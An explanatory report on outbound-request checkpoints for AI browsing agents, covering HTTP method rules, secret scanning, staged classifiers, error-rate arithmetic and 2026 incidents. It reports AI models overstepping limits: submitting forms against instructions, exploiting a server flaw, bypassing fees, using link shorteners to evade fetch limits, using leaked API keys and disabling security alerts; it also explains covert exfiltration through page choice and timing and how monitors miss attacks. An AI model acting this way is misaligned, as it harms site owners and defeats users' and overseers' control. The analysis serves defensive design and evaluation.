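POST requests cause the opposite error, because many of them only read data. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) explains that websites often use POST for searches. The search terms may be too long for an address, or too private, since addresses are more likely than request bodies to be logged. Without specific knowledge of the site, an observer can't tell that such a POST is harmless. If the hotel's availability search uses POST, a checkpoint that refuses every POST will stop the agent from finding the price.

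Reschke and colleagues define a new method, QUERY, to deal with this problem. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the HTTP standards, released it in June 2026. A QUERY request carries its search terms in the body, as POST does, but is explicitly safe. If websites adopt it, checkpoints will be able to tell declared searches from other submissions.

QUERY also undermines rules that assume safe requests have no body. Until now, that assumption was reasonable because the standard gives a body in a GET request no defined meaning and advises clients not to send one. A QUERY body may contain anything, including a private document, and a checkpoint that scans only POST bodies would miss it. Servers must reject a QUERY whose Content-Type is missing or doesn't match the body. This should make the Content-Type header more reliable in requests to legitimate sites, but an attacker's server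 can ignore this requirement too.

### Method rules in products

Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) includes a very simple method rule. Cloudflare rents out sandboxes for agents, and its customers can write small programs, called outbound Workers, that intercept every HTTP request from a sandbox. The program in the introductory example forwards GET requests. It logs the method and address of any other request, then returns error 405, "Method Not Allowed".

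On the Lisbon errand, this rule would block the analytics report in (c) and the booking form in (e). Blocking (e) would enforce the user's instruction not to submit the booking, without any hotel-specific logic. But the rule would allow (d), the most suspicious of the six requests, because it is a GET.

The example also refuses HEAD, OPTIONS and QUERY, which the standard considers safe. Browsers send OPTIONS requests to check whether one site's script may make certain requests to another site. According to the http.dev reference page *HTTP Methods*, restricting OPTIONS or PATCH (a method for partial changes) can interfere with how pages that depend on scripts display.

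According to a Google figure on the same page, HEAD, OPTIONS, PUT, PATCH and DELETE together make up less than 1.5% of requests from Google's crawlers. Scripts that run while the crawler displays a page cause these requests. A crawler only reads, so an agent that only reads would probably rarely need these methods either. The figure leaves out POST, which the crawlers also send. It is also a share of requests rather than of pages, and one blocked request may break a page.

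An operator could reduce the false blocks with exceptions for particular sites. Cloudflare lets customers write separate rules for each host and change them while the sandbox is running. A rule could allow POST requests to the path of the hotel's search form and refuse them elsewhere on the site. Somebody first has to find out what each address does, as with ceLLMate's sitemaps.

Microsoft's web filter has a preview feature that lets administrators allow or block GET, POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests. A separate condition distinguishes AI agent traffic from other traffic. Combining the two would presumably let a company allow its employees to post on a site where its agents may only read.

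The agent condition depends on Microsoft's client software, which runs on the user's device and supplies the information needed to classify the traffic. Offices that connect their whole network without that software can't use the condition. An earlier version of *Configure Web Content Filtering* had four classes of traffic (agent, browser, application and unknown), but the revised version has only "agent" and "non-agent". An agent that the software fails to recognise would presumably count as non-agent traffic, so a rule aimed at agents would not apply to it.

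### Scanning the body for secrets

A request's content type and method show that it carries data, but the checkpoint has to scan the contents to tell whether that data is private. Help Net Security's *Pipelock* describes an open-source proxy that scans AI agents' requests in this way. Its developer, Joshua Waldrep, keeps secrets with the agent, which has no direct network access, and gives network access to the proxy, which holds no secrets.

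According to Pipelock's own documentation, the proxy can scan request bodies and headers as well as addresses, but for encrypted traffic the operator must first turn on decryption. The search for secrets combines several techniques:

1. Decoding turns disguised text back into its original form. Pipelock handles base64 and hexadecimal, two common ways to write data as plain characters, along with the encoding used in web addresses and some tricks with Unicode characters.
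2. Pattern matching looks for strings with the shape of a known kind of secret. Version 2.3.0 has 48 patterns, which cover API keys (passwords that programs use), access tokens, financial account numbers and the private keys to cryptocurrency.
3. Checksums test whether a number with the right shape could be genuine.
4. Randomness measures pick out strings that look more like keys than words.

Patterns alone would cause many false blocks. A payment card number often has 16 digits, but so might a booking reference or the visitor number in an analytics report. The Luhn checksum, which card issuers use to catch typing errors, helps to tell them apart. Take the invented card number 4000 1234 5678 9017. Starting from the right, the scanner doubles every second digit and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. This gives:

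8 0 0 0 2 2 6 4 1 6 5 8 9 0 2 7

These digits add up to 60. The scanner treats the number as a possible card number because the total ends in zero. If the hotel's booking reference were 4000 1234 5678 9012, it would give a total of 55, and the scanner would let it through.

For any first 15 digits, exactly one final digit passes the checksum, so about 90% of random 16-digit numbers fail. If a site sent 1,000 such numbers as visitor references, a pattern that accepted any 16 digits would flag all of them, and adding the checksum would reduce the false alarms to about 100. Pipelock applies the same idea to other numbers, such as international bank account numbers, which use a test called mod-97 that a random number passes only about once in 97 tries.

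A checksum doesn't show whether a real card number is going to the right place. If the user had asked the agent to pay for the room, the card number would pass the Luhn test and the payment would be legitimate. The scanner needs the domain and relevance checks to distinguish that payment from theft.

Randomness measures are useful for secrets that have no fixed shape. The usual measure is Shannon entropy. If a fraction *p*ᵢ of a string's characters are the character *i*, its entropy in bits per character is

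*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

An earlier version of the Pipelock documentation describes a check for leaked environment variables, the settings where programs often store keys. The check covers values of at least 16 characters with an entropy above 3.0. The entropy of a 16-character string ranges from 0, when all the characters are identical, to 4, when they are all different.

That threshold is low. The ordinary phrase `room-with-a-view` has 16 characters and an entropy of about 3.3, so a scanner that blocked every string above 3.0 would stop much normal traffic. The threshold makes more sense for choosing which stored values to look for, because a string must then also match one of those values to be flagged. Pipelock also measures randomness in paths and subdomains, where it has no stored value to compare with. This could help with (d), but content delivery networks often give files long, random-looking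 names, so the photograph in (b) might trigger the same alarm.

Pipelock blocks a request if scanning takes too long, if it can't parse the data, if the body is too large or if it can't examine compressed content. CrabTrap cuts a long body short and has its judge decide based on the beginning. Pipelock's policy is safer against an attacker who hides a secret deep in a large file, but it will also block a long video that a user wants the agent to upload. Pipelock can also limit how much data goes to each domain, which reduces the damage from a series of small leaks.

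Help Net Security gives no figures for misses or false blocks, but the range of patterns indicates where misses are likely. A key in a known format is easy to detect, while a confidential paragraph from an email has no characteristic shape, checksum or unusual randomness. Data encoded in a way that the scanner can't reverse may also get through. The booking form in (e) would probably pass the credential scan too, because a name, an email address and two dates are not keys or account numbers.

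## How do the three checks become one decision, and how often is it wrong?

No single check can settle whether the booking form in (e) may be sent, so a checkpoint has to combine the results of several checks into one decision. The developers of browsing agents and web filters describe their checks separately. OpenAI, for example, presents its test of web addresses as one layer among several. Microsoft's filter comes closer to combining checks. According to *Configure Web Content Filtering*, an administrator can write rules that combine a site's category, the HTTP method and whether an agent sent the request. But these rules are written in advance, so they can't depend on what a user has just asked for. The sequence below combines the published parts as an illustration and doesn't describe any company's product.

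### From fixed rules to a judge

Most staged systems run the cheapest test first and save the slow one for doubtful cases. For a browsing agent, the order could be:

1. Fixed refusals stop requests to private network addresses and known data-collection sites, program downloads, and bodies that contain a recognisable key.
2. Limits derived from the task hold certain actions. For the Lisbon errand, the checkpoint holds any form that carries the user's personal details.
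3. Fixed permissions let through pages on the sites the user named, along with routine page files that have short addresses.
4. A small classifier scores whatever remains. It allows low scores, blocks high ones and passes on the rest.
5. A judge model receives each doubtful request, the user's task and a record of what led to the request.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends a similar order for coding agents. It starts with company-wide refusals that neither user settings nor manual approval can override, then applies standing permissions, and leaves everything else to case-by-case approval. The refusals have to be binding because a model may be wrong. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic argues that classifiers can influence an agent's behaviour but can't guarantee it, so limits on the agent's environment have to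 set the hard boundary.

Fixed refusals can still have gaps. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the kind of bypass. Blocklists of sites have the same weakness.

*Agent-Sentry* provides an example of the small classifier in step 4. Its decision trees use 17 features, such as which tools the agent has already used and where each value came from, to estimate the probability that a proposed action is malicious. The classifier allows an action below 0.33, blocks it at 0.66 or above, and sends anything in between for further checks. It doesn't interpret the text the agent has retrieved, so it can't follow instructions planted there. A second layer compares sensitive values, such as account numbers, with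 those from earlier harmless runs, and a judge model decides the remaining cases.

The judge handled 3.1% of decisions on the team's own benchmark, and 31% when hand-written rules replaced the trained classifier. The second layer leaves out web addresses because they change from call to call, so it would be little help with web browsing.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, divides the work differently. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a classifier approves or refuses actions in place of the user. Fixed rules allow file reads and edits inside the project. Everything else, including web fetches, goes to a language model that is instructed to block when in doubt and gives a one-word answer. If that answer is to block, the model receives the same input again and reasons through the case before deciding.

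The first stage of auto mode can allow an action on its own, but it can block one only if the second stage also flags it. *Agent-Sentry*'s classifier can allow or block an action without calling the judge. This saves some calls, but a harmless action with a high score is blocked without further review.

### Verdicts on the six requests

The Lisbon requests would go through the illustrative sequence like this:

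| Request | Step that decides | Reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Room page | Fixed permission | A GET with a short query string, to a hotel the user named | Allow |
| (b) Photograph | Fixed permission | An image load with no body and a short address, from a known content delivery network | Allow |
| (c) Analytics report | Small classifier | A known analytics company and a small body without personal details | Allow |
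| (d) Redirect | Judge model | An unfamiliar domain and several hundred unexplained characters | Block, and suggest looking for reviews elsewhere |
| (e) Booking form | Limit derived from the task | Personal details in a POST, in a task that rules out submitting the booking | Hold, and ask the user |
| (f) Booking terms | Fixed permission, then a check of the response | A GET to the hotel for what should be a PDF | Allow, but discard the file if it is a program |

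Blocking (d) may well be a mistake. The hotel's server wrote the redirect address, so the long string can contain only what that server already had, perhaps the dates and a visitor number. But the judge has no evidence about who runs the new domain. It can be strict here because the agent can easily find reviews on another site, so a false block would do little harm.

The order of the steps matters for (e). If the permission for the hotel's site came before the limit on personal details, the form would be sent immediately. Sending it to the judge would not help much, because the request doesn't show whether it would book the room. The user can at least decide whether to take that risk.

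The verdict on (c) is a policy choice. An operator who values privacy more than keeping pages working could block analytics companies with a fixed rule.

### Stored verdicts and missing answers

Checkpoints often store verdicts to avoid judging the same request twice. A stored approval should apply only to the same host, path, method and task. If the checkpoint stored its approval of (a) as "this hotel is fine", the agent could submit the booking form under an approval meant for viewing a room. NVIDIA says that actions outside the sandbox's normal limits, such as an unlisted network connection, need fresh approval every time. Requiring fresh approval for every request would be excessive for photographs, but it makes sense for forms and uploads.

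If a system stores a mistaken refusal, it repeats the mistake on later visits. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI's Aura Safety Check Can Block Your Site From ChatGPT Browsing* describes a check that OpenAI's browsing tools run before they visit a site. The tools reportedly store a block for 24 hours, a company's own allow rules can't override it, and the site's owner has no clear way to appeal. This account needs some caution because the article's author was advising a publisher whose site ChatGPT could not open, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how the system works. Microsoft Defender's web filter, by contrast, lets an administrator override a category block. *Web Category Filtering* advises companies to expect wrong labels and set up a process for requesting exemptions.

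The checkpoint also needs a rule for when a check times out or returns an unusable answer. OpenAI's site check reportedly allows the visit if the lookup fails, whereas CrabTrap and Pipelock refuse by default. The data company Snowflake has built a detector that reviews agents' sessions for dangerous activity and records empty replies and unreadable output as failures, not as harmless results.

During live browsing, if the judge doesn't answer in time, the checkpoint's decision could depend on what data the request can carry. It could allow an image request with no query string and refuse anything with a body or a long address. An outage would then break fewer pages, and an attacker would gain little by slowing the judge down.

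Before enforcing the sequence of checks, an operator can run it in a log-only mode, like the audit mode that Zarov and colleagues use. The trial gives no protection while it runs, and it can't show how an agent would react to a refusal. *Agent-Sentry*'s evaluation can't show this either, because it replayed recorded runs instead of letting live agents respond to each block.

### How small error rates add up

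A false-block rate that looks tiny for one request can disrupt many tasks. Let *f* be the chance that the classifier stops a harmless request, and let *n* be the number of harmless requests in a task. If errors are independent, all *n* requests get through with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false block is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Six pages with 50 requests each make 300 requests. If *f* is 0.1%, the chance is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. The table shows how quickly it changes:

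| False-block rate per request | 50 requests | 300 requests | 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 95% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 3% | 10% |

Real errors tend to cluster, since a bad rule for one content delivery network blocks every photograph stored there. Suppose the 300 requests come in 30 groups of ten, and the classifier always gives a whole group the same verdict. With *f* still at 0.1%, only about 3% of tasks have a false block, but each affected task loses at least ten files. The average number of blocked requests is the same in both cases, so an operator who knows only that average can't tell whether the blocks are spread thinly across many tasks or concentrated in a few.

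### When almost every request is harmless

Even a fairly accurate classifier will mostly block harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, the classifier catches 95% of those, and *f* is 0.1%. Out of 10 million requests:

- 100 are harmful, and the classifier blocks 95 of them.
- 9,999,900 are harmless, and the classifier blocks about 10,000 of them.

Only about 1 in 100 blocked requests is harmful. A person who spent one minute reviewing each block would need about 168 hours to confirm 95 harmful requests. For half the blocks to be correct, the false-block rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

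The share of blocks that are correct depends heavily on the assumed rate of harmful requests. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, nearly half of the same classifier's blocks would be correct. An operator therefore can't work out how likely a block is to be correct from the classifier's error rates alone.

Overall accuracy is even less informative, because a filter that never blocked anything would be 99.999% accurate in the example above. Snowflake cites 98.2% accuracy for fast decision models it plans to use in its detector.

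### Checks that miss the same requests

Suppose the domain, relevance and content-type checks each miss 10% of harmful requests, and the checkpoint blocks a request if any of them flags it. The combined miss rate is then 0.1%, the product of the three rates, but only if the checks fail independently.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 harmful requests, 80 get past all three checks because they send private details to a reputable site, on the subject of the user's task, in an ordinary form. Each check also misses 20 of the other 920, so its miss rate is 10%. Even if those extra misses are independent, the combined miss rate is about 8%, which is about 80 times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying the three individual rates.

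The individual rates give only an upper limit for the combined rate, which is the lowest of them, 10% here. To find the actual combined rate, an evaluator has to run the checks together on the same attacks.

Checks that use different evidence are less likely to fail together. Claude Code's auto mode scans web pages and other tool results for planted instructions. Its action classifier doesn't receive those results, so text that misleads the agent can't directly mislead the classifier. Anthropic argues that getting past both layers is much harder than getting past either one. This is plausible, but an attack could still get past both by using innocent-looking text to prompt an ordinary-looking action. Anthropic gives no miss rate for the two layers together.

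Using several checks also causes more false blocks. If each of three checks wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless requests and any one can block, the combined rate can reach 0.3%. Auto mode avoids this by blocking only when both of its stages agree, though this lets more dangerous actions through.

### Error rates in working systems

There is little direct evidence about network-level classifiers. Of the 39 papers on containing AI agents in Rashidi's survey, only one falls under network egress control, although the survey lists ceLLMate separately under isolation. Researchers also rarely test competing isolation and access-control designs on a shared benchmark. The figures below come from systems that evaluate agents' actions or sessions, not network requests.

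*Agent-Sentry* checks an agent's tool calls, not its network requests. On two existing benchmarks, it blocked 94.3% of the injections that had succeeded against the unprotected agent. It allowed 95.1% of harmless runs according to the paper's abstract, or 95.4% according to its introduction. These rates are per run, so a single false block counts against the whole run. To match the 95.1% figure on a browsing task with 300 independent decisions, a classifier could falsely block only about 1 in 6,000.

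The results for shopping and GitHub agents are more relevant to web browsing. On the team's larger benchmark, *Agent-Sentry* allowed 91.8% to 93.7% of those agents' harmless runs, compared with at least 97.0% for the other five. Shopping and GitHub agents often have to use values from product listings or other people's posts. The judge sometimes couldn't tell legitimate values from planted ones, a problem browsing agents have on almost every site.

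Anthropic's first published figures for auto mode also concern a coding agent's actions, not network requests:

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Exfiltration attempts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the first had flagged, but it also cleared about 11% of the dangerous ones. That is a good tradeoff if users would otherwise turn the checks off. With a false-block rate of 0.4%, a task with 300 independent decisions would still have a 70% chance of at least one false block.

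The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. If the classifier missed nine of them, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. It could easily make the same mistake with the booking form in (e), since the user did ask the agent to prepare a booking.

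An outside test found far more misses. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with 253 actions by a coding agent, again not network requests. The tasks varied in how much an action could affect and how risky the setting was. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorisation and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. Among the 160 actions of the kind that auto mode sends to its classifier, the miss rate was 70.3%. Some of the misses therefore came from the fixed rules, which approved actions before the classifier could judge them.

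Another model labelled the actions in that experiment, humans verified the labels, and the scenarios were deliberately difficult. So 81% is no better than Anthropic's 17% as an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use. The gap shows how much a miss rate depends on the choice of test cases.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports later tests in which the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the testing used attacks that Anthropic had never received, which makes it better evidence of a real improvement.

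Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each, and no attack succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded when the same models ran without auto mode, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop, and the result is little evidence of how well it works. According to The Tribune, Anthropic's newer blocking tools also stopped every case from the company's review of unintended actions, but a test on known incidents can't measure how often they would miss new ones.

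Snowflake's review covered whole sessions, not network requests. The company's detector had flagged 610 sessions from internal use of agents. Reviewers confirmed 21 detections, or 3.4%, and classed 561 sessions as authorised work. Another 2 were candidate detections and 26 needed more context. Even if those 28 all proved harmful, 92% of the flagged sessions would still be legitimate. Many of the legitimate sessions involved security reviews or troubleshooting, which can look like an attack from the commands alone.

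Snowflake says these figures don't represent the detector's accuracy in production. They also can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because the detector selected the sessions for review. Snowflake reviewed the sessions before allowing the detector to block anything, so the 561 false alarms didn't interrupt anyone's work.

### Block, ask or end the task

When the checkpoint finds a problem, it can end the task, ask the user, or refuse the request and let the agent continue. Refusing is usually the least disruptive. Auto mode returns the reason for the refusal, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not try to get round the block, so a false block normally leads to just one retry. At one company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one refusal, so ending every session at its first block would be very disruptive.

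Letting the agent continue also gives a hijacked agent more chances to exfiltrate data. If each attempt independently has a 5.7% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts succeeds 16% of the time, and at least one of 20 succeeds 69% of the time. The real chances are probably lower because repeated attempts usually resemble each other, but the number of retries still needs a limit. Auto mode stops and turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is available, it ends the session.

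Ending the task immediately makes sense when there is strong evidence of an attack or an attempt to escape the sandbox. It works best if the check finishes before the action does. The monitor in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor detects a problem. Stopping the agent doesn't undo that action, and OpenAI's interface has no general way to resume the conversation. OpenAI tells developers not to retry the blocked work automatically and to have someone review any changes the agent made.

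People often approve prompts without reading them, so asking the user may not be the safest choice. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and later reported 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because most of the actions are probably safe.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence. Only 13.6% of the testers refused a dangerous command, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, but that hardly explains the decline during a session.

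Some users also avoid prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. A browsing checkpoint that asked about every unfamiliar domain would probably lead people to turn it off too. If only 1 warning in 100 were justified, users' experience would make approving everything seem reasonable.

People pay more attention to some questions than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than caution, but the difference suggests that a browsing agent should ask about its permissions once, before it starts, as ceLLMate does. It could then save later questions for requests like (e). There it could say plainly that the hotel is about to receive the user's name, email address and dates, and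 that sending them may book the room.

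## What have such checks missed on the live web, and what can no check of single requests settle?

Asking the user about the booking form in (e) helps only if the agent can't send the form without an answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, as mentioned earlier, submitted a form despite an instruction to stop before doing so. AI companies and outside researchers published many such cases in 2026. Most of the accounts describe the agents' actions in more detail than the network checks around them, so they are better evidence of what a classifier would have to detect than of how often one fails.

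### Forms, fees and a university's server

On 9 October, Anthropic reported four kinds of unintended action by Claude models during evaluations and internal use. The models submitted sensitive forms on real websites, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link shorteners to avoid limits in their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. The company notified each agency and briefed the White House.

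In one case, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university-hosted scientific analysis tool. The model then found a vulnerability in a script and used it to run commands on the server, The Tribune reports. In another, a model submitted a police tip form with invented information. The tip ended up as spam, and nobody forwarded it.

All these actions needed outbound requests, so a checkpoint could in principle have stopped them. The table gives the likely result of each check, based on the published descriptions.

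| Action | Domain check | Relevance check | Content-type analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running commands on the university's server | Allows it, since the task needs that site | Could block it if the judge can tell an attack from ordinary use of the tool | Could flag text that looks like an attack |
| Submitting a form against instructions | Allows it | Could block it if the judge has the instruction and can recognise a submission | Finds form data, which the task may require anyway |
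| Getting round a token or fee | Allows it | Probably allows it, since the data answer the user's question | Finds little that is unusual |
| Using a link-shortening service | Fails if it examines only the short address | Probably allows it if the final page is relevant | Finds an ordinary page request |

The fee case is probably the hardest to detect. The information was available to anyone who paid, and the task called for it. A classifier could refuse the request only if it had information about the site's terms of access.

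Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal, and The Tribune reported that none of the cases is known to have involved customer data or the company's internal systems.

Some earlier incidents were more serious. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models reached the internet during tests in a third party's environment, then gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the real internet open. One model uploaded a malicious software package, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

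In August, Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that failed, no monitor was in place to intervene while the models were working. A closed network would have prevented these incidents, but it would not have suited a UK AI Security Institute test in which evaluators deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took a series of unauthorised actions in that test too. Browsing agents are also given internet access deliberately, so the problem is how they use it.

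Anthropic found two recurring faults in these incidents. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The first fault is a good argument for a check outside the model, because a rule at the checkpoint works the same way whether or not the model believes a website is real.

### Two hundred thousand requests for public data

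On 17 June 2026, AI agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, an average of over two a second. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, traced this activity through a public web archive's records. The agents were apparently looking up school statistics, but their requests included one crude hacking attempt, which failed.

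The statistics match a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests whether agents can find obscure facts online. Cable and colleagues infer that the agents were trying to answer that question and had not been told to hack anything. More than 10,000 of the requests contained a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those used a combination of search values that fits the question.

The archive also recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada on two days in May and June. The agents were looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of the requests contained attack text. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute these to OpenAI, though the behaviour resembles activity they have attributed to it.

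The known harm is small. The researchers found no case in which the agents obtained non-public information, and a Department of Education spokesperson later said the department had observed no effect on its services. But some of the agents' activity on other US government sites violated those sites' usage policies.

A content scan might have caught the 13 attack requests in Canada, which were 1.4% of the total. The rest were for old public records that the task needed, so there would have been little reason for a relevance check to refuse any one of them. The number of requests to the Department of Education was the clearest sign of trouble, but a classifier that judges each request separately doesn't count them.

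A domain check on the agents' own traffic would also have tested the wrong domain. The agents asked the web archive to fetch the pages, so their requests went to the archive, a respectable site, and the archive's machines contacted the government sites. The remote proxies described earlier expose the same weakness, and only a check that reads the whole request has a chance of finding the real target.

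### The pause at OpenAI

The incident described earlier, in which a model in training at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot through DNS, happened on 20 September. OpenAI then paused its frontier training to strengthen containment and resumed on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* mentions no damage to anyone's systems from the incident.

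The network filter did not cover DNS, so even a perfect classifier of web requests would have had no requests to check. The July break-in at Hugging Face did far more harm, and OpenAI's review of its agents' activity since then has led it to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

Other OpenAI incidents are closer to ordinary browsing. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* summarises six reports that the company released together. In one, an agent already had the data it needed but uploaded a file to a public service to try to get a source its browser could cite. In another, a model uploaded a photograph from its task to use an outside image search. Both uploads succeeded without the user's permission, but the steps they were meant to enable failed.

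An upload rule could have held both files for review. A relevance check might have approved them, because each upload was a sincere attempt to do the task. OpenAI says these are individual cases, not a measure of how often its models behave this way.

There is no reliable measure of how often such incidents happen. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of them, according to Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), which relays a report by Axios. The figure includes failed attempts, and some of the testing was meant to provoke bad behaviour. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm. The total can't be turned into a rate without the number of sessions the incidents came from.

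### Why a perfect score on known cases is weak evidence

Anthropic's newer blocking tools stopped every case in its October report, according to The Tribune. That makes a repeat of those incidents less likely, but it doesn't show how often the tools would miss new ones.

The known cases are a biased sample because they include only those that somebody detected. Suppose a review of 100 harmful sessions finds the 40 most obvious, and the developers build a tool that blocks all 40 but would block only 30 of the other 60. A test on the known cases would show a miss rate of 0%, but the true rate is 30%. Developers also know these cases when they build the tool, so they can keep fixing failures until it blocks every one.

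Even an unbiased sample would have to be fairly large. If a tool blocks all of *n* independent and representative cases, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a check misses none of 20 cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss.

Finding 300 representative cases is difficult because serious incidents are rare. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find the four cases in which models reached the open internet, according to The Next Web. If those cases spanned ten transcripts, a random sample of a million would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them.

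A better test would freeze the tool first, then use cases its developers had never seen. Some should come from ordinary sessions that no monitor had flagged, with extra samples from risky kinds of task and a correction for the uneven sampling. Others should come from outsiders who can study what the tool blocks and adapt. The agents should run live, so that the test includes what they do after a block. The test should count false blocks as well as misses, because a tool that blocked every request would also stop every known incident.

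OpenAI has tried parts of this. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, OpenAI published tests in October of its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that look for new failures by changing a task, watching the model's response and adapting their next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and trying to cross sandbox boundaries. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into fixed tests so that it can measure known failures again.

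A recorded session can't respond to new actions by the agent. OpenAI has also partly addressed this problem by starting from a real session and using a second language model to simulate the tools, so the agent can depart from the recording. A similar simulation could show what an agent does when a checkpoint refuses its request. But the simulation can contain inconsistencies, and an agent that detects them may behave differently.

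The effect of noticing a test is hard to predict. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though its absolute rates were unreliable.

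### When a permitted act and a forbidden one look identical

Better testing can reveal a classifier's errors, but some of them would remain in a perfect classifier, because the request doesn't contain the information that would settle the matter. Suppose two users' agents send the hotel identical booking forms. One user has approved the booking and the other has forbidden it. A classifier that has only the requests must treat both the same way. If it allows such a request with probability *a*, then:

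- it misses a fraction *a* of the forbidden submissions;
- it falsely blocks a fraction 1 − *a* of the permitted ones.

The two error rates always add up to 1, however good the model is. If 1 such form in 20 is unauthorised, blocking all of them stops 19 harmless submissions for each harmful one. More context can separate the two cases, and here the user's instructions would do so. But a request can be relevant to the user's task without being permitted, and often no record of permission exists.

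In one incident described in Mediafax, an OpenAI model looking for revenue data tried API keys that their owners had accidentally left in public code. One key worked and gave the model access to some descriptive information, though not to the data it wanted. A request made with someone else's key can be identical to one from the key's owner. To tell them apart, the checkpoint would need a record of which keys the user was entitled to use.

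Sometimes the user's instructions are ambiguous. OpenAI describes an agent that was told not to send Slack messages and disabled security alerts because it thought the instruction also covered monitoring notifications. A judge model given the same instruction could easily make the same mistake, so the user would have to clarify what they meant.

### A secret in small pieces

A leak can also consist entirely of requests that are acceptable one at a time. OpenAI's index of public addresses leaves this possibility open, as described earlier, because the choice among *N* known pages can carry up to log₂ *N* bits per visit. Over *k* visits, the limit is

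*k* log₂ *N*

bits. *N* should count only addresses whose visits the attacker can observe, for instance because they own the server.

A payment card number has 16 digits, but the last is a checksum calculated from the others, so the number contains at most 15 × log₂ 10, or about 49.8 bits. Each visit to one of 1,024 pages can convey 10 bits, so five visits could carry the whole number. A one-megabyte file that can't be compressed further contains 8 million bits and would need at least 800,000 visits. A limit on the number of requests therefore protects large documents much better than passwords and card numbers. If the checkpoint allowed 100 such visits per task, up to 1,000 bits could leak, enough for 20 card numbers.

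Shortening the list of addresses reduces the leak only slowly, because the leak depends on the logarithm of *N*. Cutting the list from 1,024 pages to 32 would halve the leak per visit. Banning repeat visits makes almost no difference when *N* is large. Five different pages out of 1,024, visited in a chosen order, can still carry 49.99 bits, compared with 50 if repeats are allowed.

The ban on repeat visits is much more effective when the list of pages is very short. With two pages and no repeats, the agent can visit neither, one, or both in either order. These five possibilities carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, for the whole task.

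The timing of requests can also carry information. If the attacker's server records the second of the minute in which each request arrives, timing can add up to log₂ 60, or about 5.9, bits per visit. Random delays would reduce this but slow browsing. These figures are all upper bounds, and a real attack would need an agent that followed the scheme accurately. But no limit on volume brings the leak to zero while the agent can still choose which pages to visit.

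### Effects that depend on someone else's server

The invented police tip did little harm because it ended up as spam. If the police had forwarded it, the same request could have sent officers to investigate something that never happened. Even a checkpoint that could read the whole form could not determine what the recipient would do with it.

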